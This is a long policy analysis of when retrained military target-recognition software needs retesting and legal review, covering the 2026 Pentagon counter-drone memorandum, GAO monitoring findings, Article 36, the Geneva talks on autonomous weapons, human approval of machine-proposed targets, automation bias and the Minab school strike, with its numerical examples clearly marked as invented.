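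Developers can object that the trial counts are too pessimistic because they leave out existing evidence about the recognizer. The recognizer has already identified thousands of trucks, and synthetic images can show how it handles many kinds of stripes. This evidence can reasonably reduce the number of new pictures needed when the change is incidental, such as a cage added to protect against drones. The evidence is weaker when the adversary chose the change to defeat the recognizer, because the recognizer's record comes from trucks that nobody had altered to defeat it.

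### The counter-drone memorandum of fall 2026

Pentagon leaders have tried to speed up approval for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on these weapons in late September 2026. A counter-drone system may recognize a drone by its radar echo, radio signal or appearance. An adversary can change all three, so the system's recognizer needs frequent updates.

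According to the department's press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must give a written reason to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an authority doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The memorandum also calls for faster legal reviews and for a single process to cut cybersecurity and operating approvals from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing.

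The 30-day limit would be much better than an open-ended wait. But the Azov officer said drones in Ukraine can change within three months. At that pace, a full 30-day wait would use up a third of those three months before any unit received the new recognizer.

Three of the memorandum's measures affect retesting. **Reuse of test data** means that officials should rely on relevant earlier tests when they decide on a comparable system. How safe this is depends on what they reuse. Testers can still run the new recognizer on old test pictures, but old test scores are less reliable because they describe the recognizer before retraining. Earlier results on the radio link, the launcher or the explosive should still hold if nobody has changed those parts.

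**No repeated safety review** means that the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Read literally, this calls for another review only if a change is material and also creates a new risk. But officials often need a test to find out whether retraining has created a risk. If they skip the test because they know of no new risk, they may never discover one.

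**Time-limited approvals** let a system enter service for a set period, or under conditions, when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. This is probably the most useful measure for a recognizer with few test pictures. An official could approve it for 60 days on the condition that an operator confirms each target, while the unit records the results. Those records would quickly show how often the software raises false alarms. They would be less useful for counting misses, so the unit would also need a separate record of the drones that actually came.

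Hegseth later issued a corrected copy dated November 5. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel and changed how completed legal reviews reach the Pentagon's lawyers. The article reports no change to the rules on test data, repeated safety reviews or time-limited approvals. The corrected copy also requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

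Hegseth is right that delay can do harm, since a base with an outdated recognizer may fail to stop an attack. But officials who refuse or delay approval have to explain themselves, while the press release mentions no similar record for those who approve a system too soon. This gives an official with eight test pictures a reason to approve the system despite having so little evidence. A fairer rule would require officials to state the expected harm of either decision, including how many drones the old recognizer might miss and how many friendly or civilian aircraft the new one might flag.

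The memorandum does not cover weapons that target trucks or tanks or change the rules on operational use. Many counter-drone systems are already exempt from the directive's senior review because they defend bases under an operator's supervision. The directive's testing requirements still apply to them, and the memorandum mainly affects how quickly other officials act on the test results.

### Is a retrained recognizer a material change?

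Whether retraining counts as a change that requires another full review determines if an update takes days or has to wait for that review. The directive uses the words "substantially differ" and the memorandum uses "material change", but neither document gives an example involving retraining.

Those who consider retraining a material change can point out that it alters parameters shared by every class. In Shaya's radar experiment, training on new pictures of some vehicle types made recognition of others worse, and nobody could have predicted how much worse from a description of the update. The directive also lists algorithms, targets and expected countermeasures among the changes that can end an approval, and an update in response to new camouflage may involve all three. Software changes carried a similar risk on the F-35, whose developers repeatedly broke functions that had worked in earlier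 versions.

On the other hand, the retrained recognizer may have the same task, sensor, operator and rules of use as the old one. If a weapon has approval to attack military trucks, that approval arguably covers striped ones too. The directive requires software that developers can reprogram rapidly, which would make little sense if every new set of parameters needed approval from three senior officials. The US Air Force has long not treated new threat data as a modification of the aircraft. A review that takes months can also leave crews with a recognizer known to be out of date, so requiring one does not always make the weapon safer.

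The number of changed parameters isn't enough to determine whether a weapon needs retesting. Compressing a recognizer to fit a drone's computer changes nearly all its parameters slightly but may hardly affect its answers. A user of Draper's system can add a target by typing a sentence, which changes no parameters but could make the weapon flag something no reviewer had considered.

It makes more sense to judge an update by its effects and to set the limits in advance. The original approval could allow retraining for new paint on listed vehicles without another review, provided that the sensor and the operator's role stay the same and the recognizer passes a fixed regression test. A new class of target, a lower confidence threshold or a switch from human approval to automatic attack would go back to the reviewers, as would any update that raised false alarms on civilian vehicles, however small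 the software change.

Reviewers would need good records to apply such limits. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction is about AI-assisted programming, so it may not cover retraining a recognizer, but similar records would show reviewers which pictures the developers had added since the last approval.

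Limits set in advance also have a weakness, because a series of small updates can each pass while the recognizer slowly gets worse. If every version may lose half a percentage point compared with the one before, ten updates can add up to a loss of five points. Testers can prevent this by comparing each version with the one officials originally approved as well as with the previous one.

### Updates by units in the field or by a central office

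Even a well-designed test takes longer if every update has to go to a central office and back. Units in the field could instead adapt their own recognizers. The unit that meets the enemy's changed vehicles usually notices the change first and has the newest pictures. Its soldiers also know the local roads, weather and civilian traffic. It can retrain its recognizer for those vehicles without waiting for a version that works everywhere, even when the enemy has jammed its link to headquarters.

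The directive makes the military departments responsible for testing changes, and it forbids commanders to modify a weapon in a way that requires senior review unless they have that approval. A unit could still gather pictures, label them and train a candidate model, but it could not decide by itself to let an autonomous weapon attack a new kind of target.

Pooling test data is a good statistical reason for some central control. Suppose 12 units each have pictures of five different repainted trucks. A unit that tests its recognizer on its own five can show at most about 55 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. If all the units send in their pictures, a central team has 60 trucks, and a perfect score would support a claim of 95 percent reliability at the same confidence. In practice, the team would need some of the trucks for training but would still have far more for testing than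 any unit alone.

Separate updates also make errors harder to trace. After a few weeks, each of the 12 units could have a different recognizer, and one unit's drones could ignore an object that another's would target. A unit that trains and tests its own software may overlook the same things in both steps, especially under fire. An enemy that learns how a unit collects its pictures could stage misleading scenes for it to photograph.

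These objections don't require a central office to do the whole job. Units can collect and label the pictures, because they are closest to the targets. A central team can keep the regression test and run it automatically on each candidate, so a unit with a data link gets the results within hours. If the link is down, the commander can return to an earlier approved version, raise the confidence threshold to reduce false alarms, or have operators search the video themselves. These options are all safer than attacking with a recognizer that only its own trainers have tested, although they may let more trucks through.

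A unit that has been out of contact for weeks is the hardest case for central approval. Its old recognizer may be nearly useless by then. Such a unit could reasonably use a retrained version to suggest places to look, with an operator judging each one from the video. Letting that version choose targets without an operator is much harder to justify, because a wrong label could then lead directly to an attack.

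### What the GAO found about monitoring

All these arrangements depend on someone monitoring the recognizer's performance after it enters service. In October 2026, the GAO reported to Congress on how the Pentagon applies its own guidelines for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 military uses of AI as of February 2026. The uses it examined include automatic target recognition and, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, technology to counter camouflage.

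KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, who answered for ten projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Four said the requirements for their projects did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the principles.

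A team that looks for risks should find some, so the six who had identified risks are not necessarily a bad sign. The three who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because developers have to build monitoring into a system, for example by storing the images that led to each of its answers. A team that leaves the question open for too long may field a recognizer that keeps no such records. Still, the three didn't say "no", and some of the projects were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned for deployment.

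Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The published answers also don't show whether the three projects were weapons. If they were, the directive would require their owners to monitor them for changes that call for new tests. The principles for responsible AI, by contrast, come from a memo that Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, described as less than a formal instruction.

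The office that promotes these principles has few people to help the project teams. It had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council where parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of those parts told the GAO that closer cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during the break.

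The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and define the council's duties and meeting schedule. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by October 22, KJZZ reported. Officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganized. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than imperfect alignment. For recognizers, however, monitoring can make updates faster, because developers cannot correct a failure until someone notices it.

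## Legal review of a modified weapon

Besides national policies such as the Pentagon's retesting rules, international law provides for a review in which a state decides whether it may lawfully use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out this review. The article covers new weapons but does not mention software updates, so each state has to decide which updates need another review.

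### What a state must determine

Under the article, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in its online casebook, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The relevant law includes the protocol and every other rule that binds the state. For a weapon with a recognizer, the most important rule is probably the ban on indiscriminate weapons, which users cannot direct at a specific military target.

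The words "some or all" allow a reviewer to approve a weapon with conditions. For example, a reviewer could approve a drone for use only in open desert if it reliably distinguishes tanks from civilian vehicles there but not in towns. The ICRC therefore advises lawyers, in a note on legal reviews, to examine both the weapon's design and its expected use.

Article 36 binds the states that have joined the protocol, which are the vast majority of states according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New weapons*. It does not prescribe a review procedure, but the ICRC reads it as implying that each state must set one up. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. An older ICRC page, *Review of new weapons*, noted that only a few countries were known to have a formal review system.

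The US signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty. But it has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Other rules on weapons do bind the US, including the ban on causing unnecessary suffering, and a review is the practical way to find out whether a weapon complies with them. The US could still have a legal duty to conduct reviews if Article 36 has become customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they join. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether it has, among other questions. States disagree on this. Ukraine calls legal review an "emerging standard", while Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol either, does not accept that the duty applies to every state.

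### When a modified weapon counts as new

The ICRC published an influential but non-binding guide to legal reviews in 2006, after experts from ten governments had commented on drafts. The ICRC holds that Article 36 also covers weapons modified after their initial review. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, an article from an Australian policy institute, describes this position more narrowly, as covering modifications that affect how soldiers use the weapon. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, a series from the US military academy at West Point, says only that states "may" have to conduct a review when troops modify a weapon in the field.

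Retraining a recognizer may change which objects a drone attacks, even though the drone, the warhead and the written rules of use stay the same. A state that looks only at how soldiers use the weapon could conclude that nothing relevant has changed. A better test is whether the update changes the expected effect on civilians, because the rules on indiscriminate attacks are meant to protect them.

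### The test applied to three updates

Suppose a drone's camera passes N civilian vehicles. The software wrongly flags a share f of them as targets, and an operator wrongly confirms a share q of those flags. The expected number of civilian vehicles attacked is

N·f·q.

If the drone attacks without an operator's approval, q equals 1. The table uses invented values for 1,000 civilian vehicles.

| Recognizer | Civilian vehicles flagged, and attacked if nobody checks | Attacked if the operator wrongly confirms 5% of flags |
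|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 10 | 0.5 |
| Striped trucks added, no new errors | 10 | 0.5 |
| Striped trucks added, some boldly marked civilian vehicles flagged | 13 | 0.65 |
| New class added: pickup trucks that carry troops | 40 | 2 |
| Lower confidence threshold | 50 | 2.5 |

Adding a new paint pattern to an existing target class need not change the expected effect on civilians. A military truck remains a lawful target whatever its color. If the regression test includes civilian vehicles with bold markings and shows no increase in false alarms, a lawyer has little left to review. The drones will hit more trucks, some of them with civilians nearby, but the commander already has to weigh that risk in each attack.

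Russia's orange trucks are a harder case because software trained to flag them may also flag road-repair trucks. Only the paint has changed, but updating the software to recognize it could greatly increase the risk to civilians. A rule that exempted all updates for new paint from review would therefore be too broad.

**A new vehicle class** changes what the weapon attacks, so it usually calls for a review. Adding a class for missile launchers may cause very few false alarms because few civilian vehicles look like them, but a launcher's fuel or warhead could still injure people farther away than a burning truck would. Adding pickup trucks is more dangerous because the army's pickups may be identical to civilian ones. An army pickup is a lawful target because of how soldiers use it, which a recognizer that uses only shape cannot determine. ICRC (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to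 objects that are military by nature. This rule would allow a class for tanks but probably not for ordinary pickups.

**A lower confidence threshold** is the smallest software change of the three, because developers change one number and don't retrain the model. But it can't reduce false alarms and will probably add some. Unless the original review already covered the lower setting, the state should review the weapon again, especially if it attacks without human approval.

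### How often to repeat the review

Reviewing every update follows most directly from the ICRC's broad position, but the main drawback is delay. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum aims for legal reviews within ten days. In the invented example at the start of this report, where the adversary changes its equipment every 60 days, adding ten days to a 30-day update time lowers average accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. Lawyers who receive a new version every week may also start approving updates without reading the test results.

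Supporters can reply that a review doesn't have to be long. A lawyer who knows the weapon could read a two-page comparison of the old and new versions in an hour and order a full review only if the errors on civilian vehicles had changed. This answers the objection about delay if a lawyer is available and the tests are good, but approval could still become routine because most updates will be harmless and the lawyer will get used to approving them.

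A state could instead approve a range of updates in advance, using limits like those suggested above for retesting. The legal reviewer would add a maximum rate of false alarms on a fixed collection of civilian vehicles. The United Kingdom's stated approach lends some support to this idea. In a September 2026 session in Geneva, its delegation said that legal reviewers are used to asking whether a change is material, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegation did not say that Britain approves ranges in advance, but a reviewer who applies that standard has to decide at what point a change becomes material.

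The objection to advance approval is that the lawyer approves software that does not exist yet. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon is lawful, but nobody can predict exactly what a network will learn from pictures that have not been taken yet. The reply is that the lawyer approves limits on the software's measured behavior, and any version that exceeds them is not approved. Lawyers already do something similar when they approve a weapon only for certain circumstances.

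That reply is only as good as the test. Suppose one candidate version in five would exceed the limit in real use, and the test fails to detect one in 20 of those. Each update then has a 1 percent chance of putting an unlawful version into service. Over 12 monthly updates, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11 percent.

A reviewer who approves a range for a year should consider the cumulative risk from all the updates in that year, not only the risk from one. The test also can't detect errors on types of civilian vehicles it doesn't include, so the approval should end when the drones move to a region with different traffic.

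Continuous review addresses that weakness by using results from the field. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires a weapon's owner to watch for changes that call for more tests, but it does not make this part of the legal review. A state could go further and suspend its legal approval automatically when errors exceed a limit. If the approved false-alarm rate is 1 percent and the true rate rises to 3 percent, operators would expect to reject about 15 false alarms among 500 civilian vehicles instead of 5. A rule that suspends approval at 11 or more false alarms would detect this rise 88 percent of the time. If the true rate were still 1 percent, the rule would suspend approval only 1.4 percent of the time.

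Critics can object that continuous review finds harm after it has happened, while the law requires states to make their determination before they use the weapon. If operators check every target, the 15 false alarms take up their time, but without checks the same alarms could lead to 15 attacks on civilian vehicles, and the unit might never learn what it had hit. Supporters can answer that monitoring adds to the initial review rather than replacing it. This answer is strong for weapons with an operator and reliable records, but weak for a drone that attacks out of radio contact.

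Advance approval seems the best way to allow frequent updates, provided that each version passes the fixed test before release and the approval can be suspended based on field results.

### What the Geneva talks proposed

States have discussed whether to turn such practices into common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. A group of government experts met in Geneva for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, proposed that states "should" review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Under the draft, states should also test these weapons, including in realistic simulations, before deployment and as needed throughout their service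 life.

Read literally, this wording could cover almost every successful update. An update that lets a drone recognize striped trucks it used to overlook has a significant impact on how the drone identifies targets, because that was the update's purpose. But the draft gives no examples, so a state could also argue that nothing significant has changed because the drone still attacks only military trucks.

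By September 2026, delegates were debating whether a modification's impact should have to be "substantial" to require a review. Britain and Mozambique preferred "material". Some delegations wanted to drop the paragraph on modified weapons or merge it with the one on new weapons, but Ukraine objected that the paragraph was an important safeguard. The chair's revised draft of September 3 used "material" throughout because he found "substantially" too ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript. A developer still can't tell from "material" whether a rise in false alarms from 1.0 to 1.3 percent requires a review, though the word may be more familiar to lawyers.

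Testing also divided the delegates. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while Britain wanted to require simulations only when necessary, because other evidence might be enough. Britain's version would make small updates faster, but Ukraine's would be safer for a recognizer, since results from one landscape often don't carry over to another. On September 3, when the group had little more than a day left, India said that measures to reduce risk had received less attention than other parts of the text and needed more discussion, according to another United Nations transcript.

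The proposals apply only to weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair said on September 4 that a weapon's capability determines whether it belongs in this category. The Hornet drone would therefore probably belong in it if it can attack on its own, even if Ukrainian policy requires a person to approve each strike. The chair distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have picked out and a class of targets from which the weapon selects. A drone that searches a road for any military truck would fall under the second description and be covered.

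The December draft also called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. A drone that added a new target class in flight would probably violate this provision. It is less clear whether adding examples to an existing class would, since the list of permitted targets would stay the same.

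It was also unclear how much legal force the elements would have. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a binding treaty, pointed out in March that Article 36 already requires legal reviews, and it wanted the section on reviews and testing to become the basis for legal rules. But Türkiye said in September that the text created no new duties and that each state would conduct reviews according to its existing obligations. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that the chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week and said it recommended that states consider and endorse the elements. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

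### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's members then met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure.

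The members agreed on November 21 to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before.

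The decision does not change the duty to review weapons under Article 36 or settle when a retrained recognizer needs another review. A Ukrainian drone and an American one could therefore receive the same update but go through different legal checks. Even if the experts agree on a common standard by 2028, states that reject binding rules may treat it as advice.

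## Human approval of targets a machine proposes

Most stopgaps for an outdated recognizer rely on a person who checks each target it proposes and rejects the wrong ones. This reduces false alarms if the reviewer has enough time and better information than the software. It does little about missed targets, because nobody reviews a target the software never proposed.

### In the loop and on the loop

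With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The two arrangements differ most when the operator is distracted and does nothing, because a truck then escapes if the attack needed approval and is attacked if it didn't. Jamming has a similar effect. A drone that loses its radio link can't attack a new target if it needs approval. Otherwise it can still attack, but nobody can stop it.

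US policy does not require a human in the loop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also contains the retesting rules, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define the phrase, but several of its rules partly show what it means. Operators need training in what the weapon can and cannot do. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input.

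The directive allows both arrangements. A semi-autonomous weapon roughly corresponds to a human in the loop, because an operator selects each target or a particular group of targets. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can intervene, so the human is on the loop.

Commanders can also exercise judgment before a fight. Feldman and colleagues describe how, on US Navy ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the coming mission and prepares sets of automated responses, which the captain can then activate. Preparing responses in advance makes sense against a salvo of missiles that would arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. It offers much less protection on a road used by civilians, where the traffic keeps changing.

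Other rules leave similar room for interpretation. Britain's policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

### Who checks Maven's proposals

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for planning operations and choosing targets. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven now combines data from more than 150 sources. Its recognition software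 draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Maven also proposes a weapon for each target.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews among the people who normally handle a target before an attack. Maven is used between the initial intelligence and the later reviews. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon prelomio*, on the Croatian news site tportal. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, also said humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

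The directive's rule on human judgment covers weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to Maven, which is planning software. It would apply to a semi-autonomous missile that receives its target from Maven. But the missile's operator can comply by selecting the target, even if an error entered the process much earlier.

The best-known comparison of Maven's accuracy with that of people comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose figures Bloomberg reported in February 2024. The corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The recognizers have probably improved since then, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a newer comparison. The 2024 figures also leave out false alarms. Nor do they show how accurate soldiers were after seeing Maven's answer, which matters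 most when people and software work together.

More recent claims are about speed. The 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. At 80 an hour, checking 1,000 recommendations an hour would take 13 people working without a break. None of these figures measures how many of the targets were correct.

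Maven's role has grown quickly. In a memo of March 9, 2026, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it stable funding over several years. It had more than 20,000 active users at the time. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them may never see a target, because the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, force readiness and budgeting data (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

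Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated and prioritized targets in that war. A reviewer may therefore have to judge a ranked list built from many sources, which is harder to check than a box drawn around a tank in an image.

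### What a reviewer can and cannot repair

In this example with invented figures, a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military targets. The recognizer flags 90 of the targets and 9 other vehicles. A reviewer looks at every flagged vehicle and wrongly approves 5 percent of those that are not targets. The adversary then repaints its trucks, and the recognizer now flags only 40 of the targets. The developers can't retrain the recognizer yet, so the unit lowers the confidence threshold for flagging a vehicle.

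| | Targets flagged | Targets the reviewer never sees | Other vehicles flagged | Other vehicles wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repainting | 90 | 10 | 9 | 0.45 |
| After repainting | 40 | 60 | 9 | 0.45 |
| After repainting, lower threshold | 80 | 20 | 180 | 9 |

The reviewer removes nearly all the false alarms, equally well before and after the repainting, but can't recover the 60 missed targets. The reviewer may not notice the problem, because 82 percent of the flags are still correct, compared with 91 percent before the repainting. The number of flags falls from 99 to 49, but fewer trucks on the road could also explain that.

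The lower threshold recovers 40 of the missed targets, but the reviewer, though just as careful, now wrongly approves 9 vehicles, 20 times as many as before. At 45 seconds per vehicle, the review also grows from 37 minutes for 49 flags to more than three hours for 260. If the reviewer hurries and wrongly approves 10 percent instead of 5, wrong approvals double to 18.

A unit can discover the misses by also reviewing some vehicles that the software did not flag. Before the repainting, random samples of 50 such vehicles would contain about one missed target for every two samples. Afterward, each sample would contain about three on average. Reviewing a sample takes less than 40 minutes at the same pace, and the increase in misses would show the unit that the recognizer needs an update. The drone has to save pictures of unflagged vehicles for this check, so it won't work with a system that stores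 only its detections.

### Experiments on over-reliance

The 5 percent in the example is based on the assumption that the reviewer judges each vehicle independently. But people often rely on a machine's answer instead of looking themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can lead them to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook something the machine didn't flag.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested the first kind of error in two experiments published in 2024. Volunteers controlling a simulated armed drone briefly saw a series of aerial pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then classified one of the pictures from memory, without the mark. A robot gave its opinion, which was actually random, and the volunteers could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they reversed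 their answer in more than half the cases. About 70 percent of their first answers were right, but only about half of their final answers were.

The experiments probably exaggerate the problem for a reviewer who can look at the picture again, because the volunteers could check the robot's assessment only against a fading memory. They are more relevant to a reviewer who has a few seconds and a blurred image.

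Linda Skitka and colleagues studied the second kind of error in 1999. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. The gauges showed all the information needed, but the students with the aid had stopped looking as carefully. An operator who watches live video for repainted trucks may likewise miss more of them if the software has usually pointed out the trucks.

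Automation bias varies with people's knowledge of AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI distrusted it slightly too much. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

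None of these experiments tested professional targeting staff, who have more training and more at stake. But training did not prevent the Patriot accidents of 2003, when US air-defense batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. Feldman and colleagues list trust in the system as one cause of such losses. A command could measure how often its own staff approve false alarms by adding known ones to the queue during exercises. If reviewers approve 15 of 100 and the command planned for 5 percent, its plans are too optimistic.

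### The Minab school and an outdated record

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media counted 182. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility or released its investigation, so most of the details come from unnamed officials.

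The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images showed a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The US targeting database still listed the site as military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a March New York Times report that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources also told Reuters that officials appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*.

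An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, about three years after the official record became outdated, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The official record therefore stayed wrong for about ten years in total. As with an outdated threat library, the entry no longer matched the object. But nobody had disguised the school, and its painted walls and soccer pitch were visible on commercial satellite images.

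Reports differ on how people missed this. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that the targeting platform contained alerts about old records, but that commanders disregarded them to move faster. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first. Officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The CNN and Los Angeles Times accounts could both be true if the alerts did not reach everyone who used Maven, but neither establishes this. The published reports do not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

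The case shows why the reviewer's source of information matters. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have outdated records. A reviewer who checks each proposal against the database it came from will approve all ten, because the proposal and the record agree. A reviewer who checks them against recent satellite images and notices nine of the ten changes will approve only one of the ten. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm might have made such a comparison, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

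After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reexamines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the function had already caught some anomalies. Such a function is most useful if it checks a record against other sources. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing records with public sites such as Google Maps, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. But a reviewer who knows that the software checks for outdated records may check for them less carefully.

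### Why frequent updates can confuse users

People who use a recognizer every day learn when to trust it. An operator might find that it is nearly always right on open roads but often wrong in woodland, and save the careful checks for woodland. An update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley (2025) calls this problem update opacity in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, a philosophical study that draws mainly on medical examples. It occurs when even experts cannot tell by inspection why the new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

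A better recognizer can lead to more mistakes. In an invented example, the software flags 50 vehicles on open roads and 50 in woodland. The operator accepts every flag in one setting without looking closely, but checks the flags in the other and catches 90 percent of the errors.

| | Correct flags, open road | Correct flags, woodland | Setting the operator checks | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
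| Old version | 98% | 80% | Woodland | 2 |
| New version, old habit | 90% | 98% | Woodland | 5.1 |
| New version, new habit | 90% | 98% | Open road | 1.5 |

The update raises average accuracy from 89 to 94 percent, but more than twice as many errors get through until the operator changes habits. Hatherley reports a similar effect in 2019 experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which the joint performance of people and software dropped sharply after an update and recovered as the users adjusted.

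Frequent updates give operators less time to adjust. If they need ten days and an update arrives every 30 days, they work with outdated habits a third of the time. If updates arrive weekly, they never catch up. With local retraining, a soldier who transfers to a different unit may also find that the same software gives different answers there.

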